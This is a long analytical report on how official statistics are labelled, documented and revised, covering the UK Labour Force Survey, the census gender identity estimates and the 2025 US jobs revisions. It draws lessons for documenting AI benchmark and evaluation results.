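OSR had suspended the accreditation of the LFS estimates in 2023, about 33 months earlier, and now had to decide what to do about it. Suspension is supposed to be short. Under OSR's *Suspension and cancellation of accreditation*, a producer gets 12 months to fix the problems, with an extension if little work remains. Otherwise OSR considers cancelling, which removes accreditation permanently unless the producer asks for a new assessment.

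A year is often too short for statistics to regain accreditation. OSR's *Cancelled or suspended accreditations* lists 14 sets of statistics that have lost accreditation and later regained it, only six of them within a year. One month's trade figures took a week, while the statistics on construction output took more than four years.

Ed Humpherson, the head of OSR, replied to ONS by changing 20 sets of statistics from "suspended" to "cancelled". He wrote in *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford* that he made the change because the suspension had lasted a long time and ONS wasn't seeking to end it, not because of concerns about the quality of the statistics.

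ONS had removed a warning label from its unemployment figures, and OSR had cancelled their accreditation. Each decision followed from the rules or the agencies' plans, and neither was a response to a new fall in quality. But a user who treats these marks as a guide to quality would take the label's removal as a sign that the figures had improved and the loss of accreditation as a sign that they had got worse.

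It can also be hard to tell which figures a mark applies to. ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026), published in October, had the badge for accredited official statistics at the top. The overview combines several sources, though, and its LFS estimates were no longer accredited. A reader could easily assume that the badge applied to the unemployment rate, which is an LFS estimate.

### How large was the error?

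Seven weeks after announcing the end of the label, ONS published research that roughly estimates the size of one of the survey's errors. The researchers linked survey responses to tax records, which show who is in paid employment. They reweighted the survey so that its number of employees matched those records, allowing for differences in how the two sources define an employee.

*Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) reports that reweighting lowers the estimated employment rate at the peak of the pandemic and raises it between 2022 and 2024. At the start of 2024, it raises the rate by 0.8 percentage points, or roughly a third of a million people of working age. It makes little difference in 2025. Estimates of unemployment change much less than those of employment throughout.

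During the pandemic, the survey apparently overstated employment while its estimates were still accredited. In early 2024, when the estimates were labelled "in development", it apparently understated employment by 0.8 points. In 2025 the gap had nearly closed, but the estimates still carried the label. ONS did remove the label after the improvement, which counts in its favour, but during those years users could not tell from the label how large the error was or in which direction it ran.

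The researchers call this a proof of concept and don't present it as the true level of employment. ONS put the sentence "These are not official statistics" under the title and told users to keep relying on the published series. This stage comes before the label, and ONS followed the rules closely when it published this useful early result.

People still find the official figures hard to interpret. In November 2026 the MP Chris Curtis complained that unemployment had officially fallen to 4.6% while more people claimed benefits and payrolls shrank by 32,000. Curtis (2026), in *We don't know how many people are unemployed*, accepts that these measures differ and wouldn't match exactly. The disagreement shows that removing the label didn't settle the doubts, though it doesn't prove that ONS removed it too soon.

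### When a weak survey feeds other statistics

The LFS and APS supply data for many statistics that have little to do with unemployment. The 20 statistics on Humpherson's list come from eight government bodies and cover subjects including adult smoking, trade union membership, personal well-being, healthy life expectancy and the Welsh language. In the year to March 2025, OSR suspended or cancelled 16 accreditations, up from 4 the year before, and 14 of them were because of these two surveys. The following year it suspended or cancelled 23, but only 4 were because of the surveys.

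OSR sees the increase as partly a good sign, because it shows that producers and the regulator take the code seriously. That is a fair reading of the decisions to act, but it is less reassuring that so many statistics depended on one survey.

The warnings also spread slowly. OSR removed accreditation from the main LFS estimates in November 2023. Trade union statistics and the monthly Scottish and Welsh labour market figures lost theirs in May 2024, followed by ONS's statistics from the APS in October 2024. Welsh qualifications figures kept their accreditation until April 2025, 17 months after the main LFS estimates lost it. Some of the delay may be reasonable, because the APS has a larger sample. Michael Keoghan of ONS wrote in *Request to suspend APS accreditation* that the APS's national results were still reasonably robust. But in the meantime, people using these later statistics saw an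 accreditation badge on figures that depended on a survey with known problems.

Two producers gave statistics from the same survey different labels. On 9 October 2024, the Office for National Statistics' figures from the Annual Population Survey became "official statistics in development", while the Welsh Government's became plain "official statistics". The Office for Statistics Regulation allows either label after it removes accreditation. Both choices may have been correct under a rule based on whether development work is in progress, but someone comparing Welsh figures with UK ones would still be likely to conclude, wrongly, that the Welsh data were more settled.

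OSR did not cancel the accreditation of one statistic, regional gross disposable household income, which measures how much money households in each part of the UK have to spend or save. It had suspended that accreditation along with the others in 2024, but treated the statistic separately in 2026 because the APS is only one of several sources for it, and not the main one.

A warning about an input should carry over to the statistics that depend heavily on it, and perhaps not to the rest. If a survey is 5% too high and supplies 10% of a total, the total is only 0.5% too high, but if the survey supplies 90%, the total is 4.5% too high. The same rule would work for an AI index that averages many benchmarks, one of which turns out to have a faulty grader.

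A single label can also cover figures of very different quality. Keoghan reported that headline APS results for regions were acceptable, but that some more detailed figures, such as regional unemployment by age, were based on samples too small for publication. ONS used the label "in development" for both national smoking rates and the weakest regional breakdown it still released.

### The census gender identity estimates

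The 2021 census of England and Wales was the first to include a voluntary question on gender identity: "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" People could tick "Yes", or tick "No" and write in their identity. ONS released the results in January 2023. They showed that 262,112 people, or 0.54% of those aged 16 and over, had a gender identity different from their sex registered at birth.

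The census figures were accredited from the day they were published. OSR normally assesses a new statistic after its development is complete, but it assesses the census while ONS is still preparing the results, so that users have assurance from the start. As a result, figures from a question that nobody had asked in a census before had the same accreditation as those from long-established questions on age and housing.

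Users soon noticed that people whose main language wasn't English (or Welsh, in Wales) made up 10% of the population but 29% of those recorded as trans. Many had ticked "No" without writing in an identity, which suggested that some had misunderstood the question. Scotland's 2022 census later strengthened this suspicion. It asked directly whether people considered themselves trans or had a trans history, and gave a definition and examples. The table uses the counts in OSR's *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024).

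| Main language and proficiency in English | Recorded as trans, England and Wales 2021 | Recorded as trans, Scotland 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| English (or Welsh, in Wales) | 0.42% | 0.43% |
| Another language, speaks English well or very well | 1.48% | 0.65% |
| Another language, speaks English not well or not at all | 2.24% | 0.47% |

The two censuses found almost the same rate among people whose main language was English, but among people with poor English, the rate in England and Wales was nearly five times Scotland's. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions and populations differ and the Scottish figure for the second group represents only 232 people. But so large a gap is hard to explain unless some people misunderstood the question.

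This kind of error especially affects estimates of small groups. About 45 million people answered "Yes". If one in 500 people in a group that size ticked "No" by mistake, they would add about 91,000 to the trans total, more than a third of the published number. An equal number of mistakes in the opposite direction is very unlikely because there are so few trans people to make them.

OSR concluded that misunderstanding of the question alone had very probably made the estimate too high. Other errors, such as trans people leaving the question blank, could have lowered it, so ONS couldn't say whether the total was too high or too low. OSR thought a national figure of about 1 in 200 was unlikely to be materially misleading, because it was consistent with the Scottish result and other sources. OSR had less confidence in some local figures.

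ONS was slow to convey any of this. It began research in April 2023, postponed publication twice, and in November released six pages instead of the four outputs it had announced. OSR found that ONS had focused on defending its estimates, and that the Scottish data had played a key part in changing ONS's approach. On 5 September 2024 ONS asked for the estimates to become official statistics in development, and OSR agreed a week later.

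By then the accredited figures had been in circulation for 20 months. Shropshire Council and West Yorkshire Combined Authority had published local summaries or maps, the House of Commons Library had done similar analysis, and a charity had made an interactive map comparing gender identity with deprivation. All of these used the data at local level, where they were weakest. OSR found no policy decision that directly cited the data. It also doubted that casual users would find or understand the limitations, because many would trust the figures on the basis that ONS had published them.

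### Was "in development" the right label?

The "in development" label would have been appropriate in January 2023, because the question was new, there was little to compare the answers with, and there was more to learn from testing. OSR reached the same view with hindsight and said it would review how it accredits statistics at first publication.

By September 2024 the label fit less well. ONS can't ask the 2021 question again, and the next census is not until 2031. It was working on a better question for future surveys and had promised more guidance on the existing estimates, but neither would correct the answers it had already collected. *Gender Identity Statistics*, ONS's letter to the regulator, gave two reasons for the change. One was that knowledge of how to measure gender identity was still evolving, which fits the rule. The other was that the new designation "helps to signal the limitations",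 which is a warning about quality.

Both agencies understandably accepted the label. The alternative was to call the estimates plain official statistics, which would have given readers no sign that the question had been misunderstood. Unlike the ECB's scheme, the UK's has no mark for a figure that is usable with care but has a known flaw and won't get better.

OSR's list of removed accreditations describes the gender identity case as "suspended", but its guide to the process gives the case as an example of "cancelled". Cancellation would make more sense, because suspension is for problems that a producer can fix within a year.

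The decision worked well in one respect, because the warning applied only to the figures that needed it. In *Conclusions of OSR's review of gender identity estimates for England and Wales*, Humpherson confirmed that the problem was unique to the gender identity question and that every other census result kept its accreditation.

### What readers took the labels to mean

Three second-hand accounts of these decisions got the labels wrong in the same direction. When OSR suspended the accreditation of the APS, Reuters ran the headline *UK regulator suspends official status for some regional labour data*. The data had lost their accreditation, as the article went on to mention, but they were still official statistics.

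"Official statistics in development" are a type of official statistic. Thompson (2024), in *UK Census Gender Identity Statistics*, a page for sociology students, wrote that the census estimates were no longer official statistics and were "now just" official statistics in development. ONS continued to publish the trans population estimate, but PinkNews' *Trans population estimate dropped by ONS due to ‘confusing’ census question* (2024) made the relabelling sound like a withdrawal.

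These three examples suggest that putting "official" in the name, as participants in the wording tests had preferred, doesn't prevent such mistakes, though they can't show how common the mistakes are. In all three, established figures changed status after problems became public, so it was natural to read the change as a judgment on their quality. That reading also fits the experiments in which people treated a vague rating of evidence much like a low one.

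OSR can tell statisticians not to use the label for poor quality, but it can't stop readers from taking it that way. An openly worded label like the ECB's matches what readers are likely to assume, but producers might be more reluctant to apply it, since few will willingly call their own work second-rate. That reluctance is a good reason for the UK to keep a neutral name for new statistics, but a weaker reason to use the same name when an old statistic has gone wrong.

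## What does a quality declaration tell users that a label cannot?

A quality declaration is a structured statement, published with a figure, that sets out its method, coverage, accuracy, comparability and limits. It can include details that a label, which is either present or absent, cannot, such as that the national figure is sound but the regional ones are weak, or that an estimate is probably 0.8 points too low. A declaration also describes the figure whether or not anyone is still working on the method. When ONS took the "in development" label off its unemployment figures in August 2026, it removed a warning while some of the survey's weaknesses remained, a problem that a declaration avoids.

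### The five European dimensions

Eurostat and the EU's national statistical offices describe quality under five headings. The last column applies them to the UK's Labour Force Survey (LFS) as it stood in October 2026.

| Dimension | Meaning | Labour Force Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the figure meets users' needs | Covers national employment and unemployment, but the sample is too small for detailed regional analysis |
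| Accuracy and reliability | How close the estimate is to the true value, and how close first estimates are to later ones | Employment rate about 0.8 points too low at the start of 2024 but close in 2025, on ONS's experimental reweighting |
| Timeliness and punctuality | How soon the figure appears after the period it covers, and whether it appears on the promised date | No survey estimates between October 2023 and February 2024 |
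| Accessibility and clarity | Whether users can find and understand the figure | Explanations of the survey's problems scattered across ONS's website in 2024 |
| Coherence and comparability | Whether the figure fits with other sources, and whether users can compare it across times and places | Differs from payroll counts, which leave out self-employed people; an online survey will probably replace it in November 2027 |

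Statisticians call an early estimate reliable if later revisions barely change it, and accurate if it is close to the true value. Suppose an agency first reports growth of 1.5% and later revises it to 1.6%. The first estimate was reliable, but if the survey behind both figures missed most small firms, true growth might have been 2.5%, and both figures would be inaccurate. A score from an AI benchmark with a faulty grader can be reliable but inaccurate in the same way.

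OSR's *Spotlight on Quality Framework*, designed for assessing economic statistics, links these dimensions to the mistakes they help prevent. Users who know how accurate and reliable a figure is are less likely to act on a small, meaningless change. Information on coherence and comparability helps them choose sensible comparisons, and timeliness information helps them see which period the figure covers.

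Under the framework, producers should also judge a figure's strengths and limits separately for each use, including uses they hadn't planned for. They should explain the size and nature of any bias as well as the random error, and give separate quality information for detailed breakdowns. The dimensions can conflict, since publishing sooner often means using less data. An evaluator who reports a score on the day a model comes out, after only a few runs, faces the same trade-off.

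OSR distinguishes the quality of a statistical series from metadata about one release, such as that month's response rate. Such metadata go out of date quickly and can then mislead users about quality. The description of an AI benchmark might stay the same for a year, while the model version, settings and number of runs change with every result.

### What a score can prove

Researchers have proposed several comparable forms for AI evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Researchers from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research organisation GovAI, Stanford University and other institutions wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

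Their standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat that the test concerns, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the human baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives, so a test with an AI grader and a human baseline has 23 to meet. For each criterion that applies, a reader gives the report a full point, half a point or nothing.

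The criteria on interpretation cover information that a label such as "preliminary" cannot convey. To get full credit, a developer must state which scores would show that a model has a dangerous capability, which would show that it does not, and whether the developer chose these thresholds before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, because answering the questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. For the same reason, a higher score, such as 70%, is only weak evidence of danger.

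The information must also be in the model report. If a benchmark's original paper gives human scores but the company's report omits them, the company gets no credit for them. ONS's scattered explanations and METR's separate *Notes* show why this strict rule makes sense. Developers may withhold dangerous details if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

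McCaslin and colleagues tried their scoring on several existing model reports, and had five people score two of them independently. The aim was to find unclear criteria, so this tested the standard more than the companies. They also cite problems that earlier reviewers had found, such as claims that a model beat the average human without clearly describing the humans it was compared with. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a benchmark that the company had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The change may have improved the test, but readers can't compare the score with results on the original version.

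A complete report can describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a company could meet their reporting standard with a badly flawed evaluation, as long as it disclosed enough for outsiders to see the flaws.

### One card, field by field

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, designed a shorter form for general-purpose models after reviewing 68 papers on evaluation reporting. They then filled it in for three models to see which details the existing reports contained. This is their card for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI:

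| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input and output | Text only |
| Languages tested | English |
| Capability tests | Nine benchmarks, with scores from 23.2 to 85.1 |
| Metric for each capability test | Given for all nine |
| Prompting | No worked examples in the prompt for three tests; between 3 and 15 examples for the other six |
| Safety tests | One, with a score of 80.6 |
| Metric for the safety test | Not available |
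| Outside risk assessment | Not available |

The model's best score, 85.1, is on school-level mathematics problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Someone planning to ask it such questions without examples should expect a different result. The safety score, 80.6, is much harder to use because its metric is missing. It could be the share of harmful requests that the model refused or an average over several kinds of test. The card for another model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, has no metric for six of its 11 benchmarks and no safety score.

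These gaps are useful because a page of scores doesn't show which tests are missing. But the card has no field for intended uses, known faults or plans to retest. A developer could put these in the footnotes, though the form doesn't prompt for them.

Dhar and colleagues propose a way to challenge a result. Developers would link each report to a form for reporting flaws, name the team that handles them, and publish deadlines for responding. If the team confirmed a flaw, the developer would correct the report or run further tests. None of the other three standards described here has such a detailed complaints procedure.

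### An audit of about 102,000 results

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a separate project with a similar name, *Evaluation Cards*. They drew its list of fields from a review of 52 papers and refined the system through interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Their software gathers details from existing databases and leaderboards, rather than waiting for developers to fill in a form, and shows readers what is missing. The 28 fields include a benchmark's goal, its limitations and its "out of scope uses", meaning uses that its results don't support.

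In the first half of 2026 the software covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the randomness setting or the maximum length of an answer. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them.

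Documentation of the benchmarks was also thin. The median benchmark had only three of 28 fields filled in (10.7%). That figure probably makes the documentation look worse than it is, because the software had found a detailed description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and the median most likely falls among the rest. Their original papers may contain details that never reached the database. A reader who relies on a leaderboard also lacks those details, but a more careful reader could sometimes find them.

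The missing details matter most when sources disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than five points. For the model QwQ-32B, the company Artificial Analysis reported a score of 76.4 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, while the benchmark's own leaderboard listed 70.4 and a leaderboard run by Hugging Face listed 12.0. Chance can't explain a gap of 64 points, so the three sources must have run, scored or scaled the test differently.

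### Government guidance

Canada's innovation department (ISED), which houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, proposes in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators of all kinds report at least the purpose of the test, the situations it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation, and any conflict of interest.

ISED wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval. Evaluators should also say how far people checked the automatic scoring, because an AI grader might systematically mistake polite answers for refusals. They should report when they wrote the questions, because some answers go out of date, such as the name of Canada's prime minister, and the benchmark then needs a new answer key.

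ISED accepts that public reports may have to leave out hacking methods, weapons-related questions and test items that could end up in a model's training data. The guidance suggests different versions of a report for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who needs the full details to fix a problem.

In the United States, NIST's draft guide to benchmark evaluations is mainly for technical staff and covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, evaluators should include confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims, and not generalise beyond what they tested. These are good practices, but they leave the layout of the report to each evaluator. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,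 Evaluation and Science built on the draft in its own guide but excluded the interpretation of results.

NIST has since turned to another kind of test, uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.)

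### What the AI standards leave out

The next table compares the three research proposals and ISED's list with OSR's framework for official statistics.

| Information | OSR | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes, as the threat the test informs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the result doesn't support | Limits for each use | Partly, as limits on what a score shows | No | Yes | Partly, as limits on generalising |
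| Known errors | Size and nature of bias | Partly, through checks on questions and grading | Only through flaw reports | Limitations and risks | Likely sources of error |
| Comparability over time | Yes | No | No | Partly, through differences in set-up | Partly, through questions that go out of date |
| Expected changes | Separate entry for provisional estimates | No | Only corrections after a flaw report | Optional status field | No |

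The AI standards are weakest on expected changes and next weakest on comparability over time. STREAM has a criterion for predictions, but it covers how models will perform in the near future, not whether the developer will revise the published score. In Evaluation Cards, a developer can mark a model or benchmark as maintained, deprecated or superseded. Reuel and colleagues found that field empty in every record. The field was new and only a voluntary disclosure could fill it, so the empty records don't show that developers refused. But the software also couldn't get the information from any of the published sources it searches.

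The gap probably exists because these standards grew out of concern about whether other researchers could repeat a test. For that purpose, a record of the test as it was on one day is enough. Statistical agencies publish the same series every month or quarter, so their users also want to know whether this month's figure is comparable with last month's and whether it will be revised by next month.

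AI evaluators increasingly publish series of results too. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by more than half, though the model was the same. A detailed account of either test would not have been enough to stop someone from comparing one model's old figure with another's new one. A standard field for comparability would give every publisher a fixed place to warn against such comparisons.

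### Who vouches for the declaration?

A declaration usually comes from the organisation that gains most from making a good impression. In the wording tests that led to the "in development" label, OSR found that producers' own statements of compliance did not reassure people, who wanted evidence.

Participants reacted much better to a statement that the regulator had independently reviewed the statistics in a named month and year. They still wanted a link to the code so they could read the standards themselves. Some also wanted repeat checks, because a review only covers the figures as they were at the time. Most participants were government analysts, who would probably be more willing than the public to trust a producer's claims, so their doubts are worth taking seriously.

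An AI company would do better to publish evidence, such as how often human checkers agreed with the automatic grader, than to call its evaluation "rigorous". If it can't publish the evidence safely, the closest equivalent to a regulator's review is the statement from an outside party that McCaslin and colleagues propose. The statement needs a date and a model version, since the company may change the model a month later.

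Confirmation by a second party is still rare. In the Evaluation Cards database, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, often an outside evaluator rather than the model's developer. The share with results from the developer alone was 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents but only 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The safety figure may be too low, because the database draws heavily on leaderboards and could miss tests that companies describe only in their own reports.

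### Does anyone read them?

One objection to quality declarations is that hardly anyone will read 28 fields to understand one number. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly strong. All the policy staff Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that people in policy roles need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. OSR's doubts about casual users of the census gender identity figures also support the objection.

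Defenders of declarations can reply that they were never meant for most readers, but for the journalists, auditors, insurers and researchers who read documentation for a living and whose work other people rely on. ErnestScribbler and Fithian could reanalyse METR's time horizons because METR had published far more than a headline figure. Very few people will ever examine those data, but everyone else could learn from the reanalyses which of METR's conclusions were robust. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results now feed into regulatory compliance, professional certification and insurance. The Box Commons wanted NIST's guide to acknowledge the non-technical people who use these results.

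However, journalists don't always pass on what they read, as the trial with UK press offices showed. A declaration also can't contain what its producer doesn't know or won't admit. In a declaration published with the gender identity figures in January 2023, ONS could have warned users that the question was new, but not that some people had misunderstood it, because ONS had not yet recognised this.

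Evaluation Cards deals with the length problem by showing the same record in two ways. Researchers can open a detailed view that lists each missing setting. Everyone else first sees a plain summary with three fixed entries: what the benchmark measures, its main caveat, and whom it is for. When prompt settings are missing, the summary reads, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A journalist could copy that sentence into a story, which is how cautious wording tended to survive in the press-release trial.

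One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that the time saved was "huge", because most of the necessary information was in one place. That is encouraging, but the researchers were asking about their own product. They plan to study systematically how people use the cards, but nobody knows yet whether people who read the summary make better decisions than people who see only a score.

Declarations also take time to write. Reuel and colleagues think earlier forms were not widely adopted partly because evaluators had to enter the same information repeatedly. Their system uses a language model to draft benchmark descriptions from published papers, and automatically flags statements the papers may not support. This makes the descriptions quick to produce, but the model could drop a qualification or broaden a claim, as models did when summarising medical research. McCaslin and colleagues instead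 wrote sample answers for every criterion and found that many needed only a few sentences. Evaluators who ran a test properly should already know how many questions it had and which version of the model they tested.

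## How should a published figure be revised or corrected?

Most AI reporting standards have no field for whether a score is likely to change. Statistical agencies cover this in a revision policy, a public document that explains when and why they change published figures and how they tell users. The policy matters most when a figure changes, because users have to judge whether the publisher has received better data or made a mistake.

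### Planned revisions and unplanned corrections

Eurostat's general revision policy, adopted in 2023, distinguishes three kinds of change. Routine revisions happen as more data arrive, for instance when a member country sends updated figures. Major revisions are rarer and follow a new census, a new base year for an index, or a change in definitions. Eurostat plans these well in advance, warns users, and tells them the likely effect if it can. Unscheduled revisions usually correct errors.

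The Office for National Statistics (ONS) calls a change a "revision" when it comes from better data, routine recalculation or improved methods, and a "correction" when it is unplanned and follows the discovery of a mistake. For a correction, ONS puts a blue "Correction" banner at the top of the affected publication and explains what went wrong.

Frequent revisions are normal for a publisher that releases figures early, but frequent corrections suggest that it doesn't check its figures carefully enough. METR's March 2026 change to its time horizons was a correction because it fixed a calculation mistake.

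In its 2017 manual on quarterly national accounts, the IMF, which advises countries on economic statistics, recommends announcing a planned revision in the previous quarter's press release. The manual's model announcement has a part headed "Changes in This Issue" and another headed "Changes in the Next Issue", which gives the date, names the method that will change, and refers users to a paper on the size of the effect. A benchmark maintainer could do the same with a sentence such as "In March we will switch the coding tasks to a new grader that raised scores by 2 to 4 points in our trials."

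The UK's technology department, DSIT, asks for a fuller explanation when a revision is "substantial", meaning outside the normal range for that statistic. If the department expects a substantial unplanned revision but can't make it yet, it should say so in advance. A publisher needs a record of its past revisions to judge which ones are substantial.

The IMF advises against revising less often just because each change can look like an admission of failure. Saving up new data can make the eventual revision larger, and users may find out that the agency was withholding better information. But the IMF also warns that an estimate based on very incomplete data can mislead more than it informs, in which case the agency should publish its first figure later.

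### Keeping the old figures

When an agency revises a figure, the new number usually replaces the old one in its database. Unless someone has saved the old number, it is "permanently lost", as Eurostat puts it. A vintage is a copy of a series as it stood on a given date. Eurostat publishes vintages of unemployment, industrial production and GDP. Researchers can use them to see what figures policymakers had when they made a decision, which may be quite different from the current figures.

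Vintages fit naturally into a table called a revisions triangle. This one uses some of the invented growth rates in the IMF's manual, in per cent:

| Quarter of 2010 | Published June 2010 | Published Sept 2010 | Published Dec 2010 | Published March 2011 | Published June 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Second | | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Third | | | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
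| Fourth | | | | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Each column shows what users could see on one date, and each row shows the history of one quarter. The estimate of growth in the last quarter of 2010 started at 1.4% and ended at 0.6%. In March 2011, that quarter was on its first estimate while the first quarter of 2010 was on its fourth, so the newest number in the column was the least settled. An AI leaderboard has the same problem when it lists a model tested yesterday beside one whose results have been checked for a year.

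### Using past revisions to judge a new figure

A revision is the later figure minus the earlier one. In the IMF's notation, R = L − P, where P is the preliminary estimate and L is the later one. Two averages summarise a set of n revisions:

mean revision = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

mean absolute revision = (|R₁| + |R₂| + … + |Rₙ|) / n

The vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored, so −3 counts as 3.

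Suppose an evaluator publishes a first score for each new model on release day and a final score a month later. For the last five models, the revisions were −2, −3, +1, −2 and −4 points. The mean revision is −2 points, and the mean absolute revision, which ignores the signs, is 2.4 points.

The mean revision measures bias, or whether first scores tend to be higher or lower than later ones. Here, first scores have been two points too high on average, so if the next model's first score is 70, a user's best guess for its final score is 68. The mean absolute revision measures the typical size of a change in either direction. Here it is 2.4 points, so users can't rely on a one-point lead in a first release.

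Users need both the mean revision and the mean absolute revision. Revisions of −3, +3, −2 and +2 have a mean of zero, so users have no reason to adjust the next score up or down. But their mean absolute revision is 2.5, so those first scores are about as unstable as the ones in the example.

The apparent bias could also be due to chance, because there are only five revisions. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the mean of −2 runs from about −4.3 to +0.3, which includes zero. Both averages exclude any error that nobody has noticed, such as one caused by a faulty grader.

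A new series has no past revisions to average. The IMF suggests that agencies simulate revisions before launch by producing "first" estimates for past years from only the data they would have had at the time. An AI evaluator could do this with saved results by calculating what it would have published for older models after the first few runs.

### The US jobs figures of August 2025

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has one of the best-documented revision policies. Each month it surveys about 119,000 businesses and government agencies (Manning and Mance, *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*). It publishes a first estimate of the change in jobs about three weeks after the period covered, then revises that estimate in each of the next two months. Once a year it adjusts its estimate of total employment to match tax records, which cover nearly all employers.

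The monthly revisions happen mainly because some employers reply late or correct their answers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025) explains. BLS publishes a table of these revisions back to 1979. Its *Technical information* page, archived in 2012, already explained the mean revision and the mean absolute revision to users.

On 1 August 2025, BLS reported that the economy had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. BLS called these revisions "larger than normal" in its release, which *July Employment Report* (Calculated Risk, 2025) quotes. The next table gives the three estimates for each month from BLS's revision history.

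| Change in jobs, 2025 | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | +139,000 | +144,000 | +19,000 |
| June | +147,000 | +14,000 | −13,000 |
| July | +73,000 | +79,000 | +72,000 |

Hours after the report came out, President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. Camino Gonzalez's *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report* (2025) reports that Trump called the figures "rigged" and accused McEntarfer of manipulating them, but gave no evidence. BLS named William Wiatrowski, a longtime official, as acting head, according to Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025).

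The revisions were unusual. Since 2003, the average change from one estimate to the next has been 33,000 or 34,000 jobs in either direction, so the cuts to May and June were each about four times the typical size. Outside the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021, no single change between 2012 and 2024 was as large, although one came very close when BLS cut its first estimate for January 2024 by 124,000 jobs one month after publishing it.

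Late replies explain only part of the cut to May. BLS adjusts its figures for regular seasonal patterns, such as the drop in jobs every January, and recalculates this adjustment as new data arrive. In the unadjusted figures, BLS cut June by 154,000 but May by only 28,000, so most of the revision to May came from the recalculation. A reader who knew only that revisions come from late replies would still have found the cut to May puzzling.

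In all ten months of 2025 for which BLS has published both a first and a third estimate, the third was lower, by an average of 57,000. Revisions since 2003 have averaged a similar size, 51,000, but upward and downward ones nearly cancelled out, leaving a mean of +8,000. Ten downward revisions in a row are a good reason to ask whether something is wrong with the method.

The downward revisions to the May and June 2025 jobs figures are not evidence of manipulation. Revisions had also been downward on average in 2022, 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. Someone trying to embarrass him would have had little reason to publish first estimates that made the economy look better than the later ones did. BLS's later estimates also support the August report. Under its acting head, BLS cut its June estimate again, to a loss of 13,000 jobs, and its third estimate for July was only 1,000 below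 the first.

Clearer documentation probably would not have saved McEntarfer's job, but most people who heard about the revisions had no way of knowing what size was normal. The IMF recommends including a summary of past revisions in the press release for GDP, and a jobs report could do the same. It could say, "We usually change this figure by about 50,000," which is short enough for a journalist to repeat.

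### What has happened since the dismissal

Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the Heritage Foundation, to run BLS. Antoni had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report while the agency reassessed its methods, and the White House withdrew the nomination in September 2025, according to Axios' *Trump taps BLS economist to lead the data agency* (2026). That month, the Labor Department's inspector general opened a review of how BLS collects and reports jobs and inflation data (Fortune, 2025).

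The annual adjustment then brought a much larger revision. On 9 September BLS estimated that it had overstated employment in March 2025 by 911,000 jobs, or 0.6%. The final figure, in BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), was 862,000, or 0.5%. Over the previous ten years these adjustments had averaged 0.2% and never exceeded 0.3%. This revision would count as substantial by DSIT's test. Critics who thought the jobs figures were too high were therefore right about the direction.

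*Federal Statistics* (GAO, June 2026), a report from Congress's audit office, found that BLS had met its own goals for precision and for the size of revisions, and that the jobs report generally met users' needs. But users said that occasional large revisions made it less useful for timely decisions. GAO also criticised BLS for releasing little about how falling response rates affect accuracy, and for having no plan to replace the outside advice it lost when the government abolished three advisory committees in 2025.

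The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who joined BLS in 2015, as the agency's commissioner on 7 August 2026, by 51 votes to 47. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) suggested that the choice might ease concerns about trust. Three weeks after the vote, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimated the next annual adjustment at −79,000 jobs, or −0.1%. The final figure is due in February 2027.

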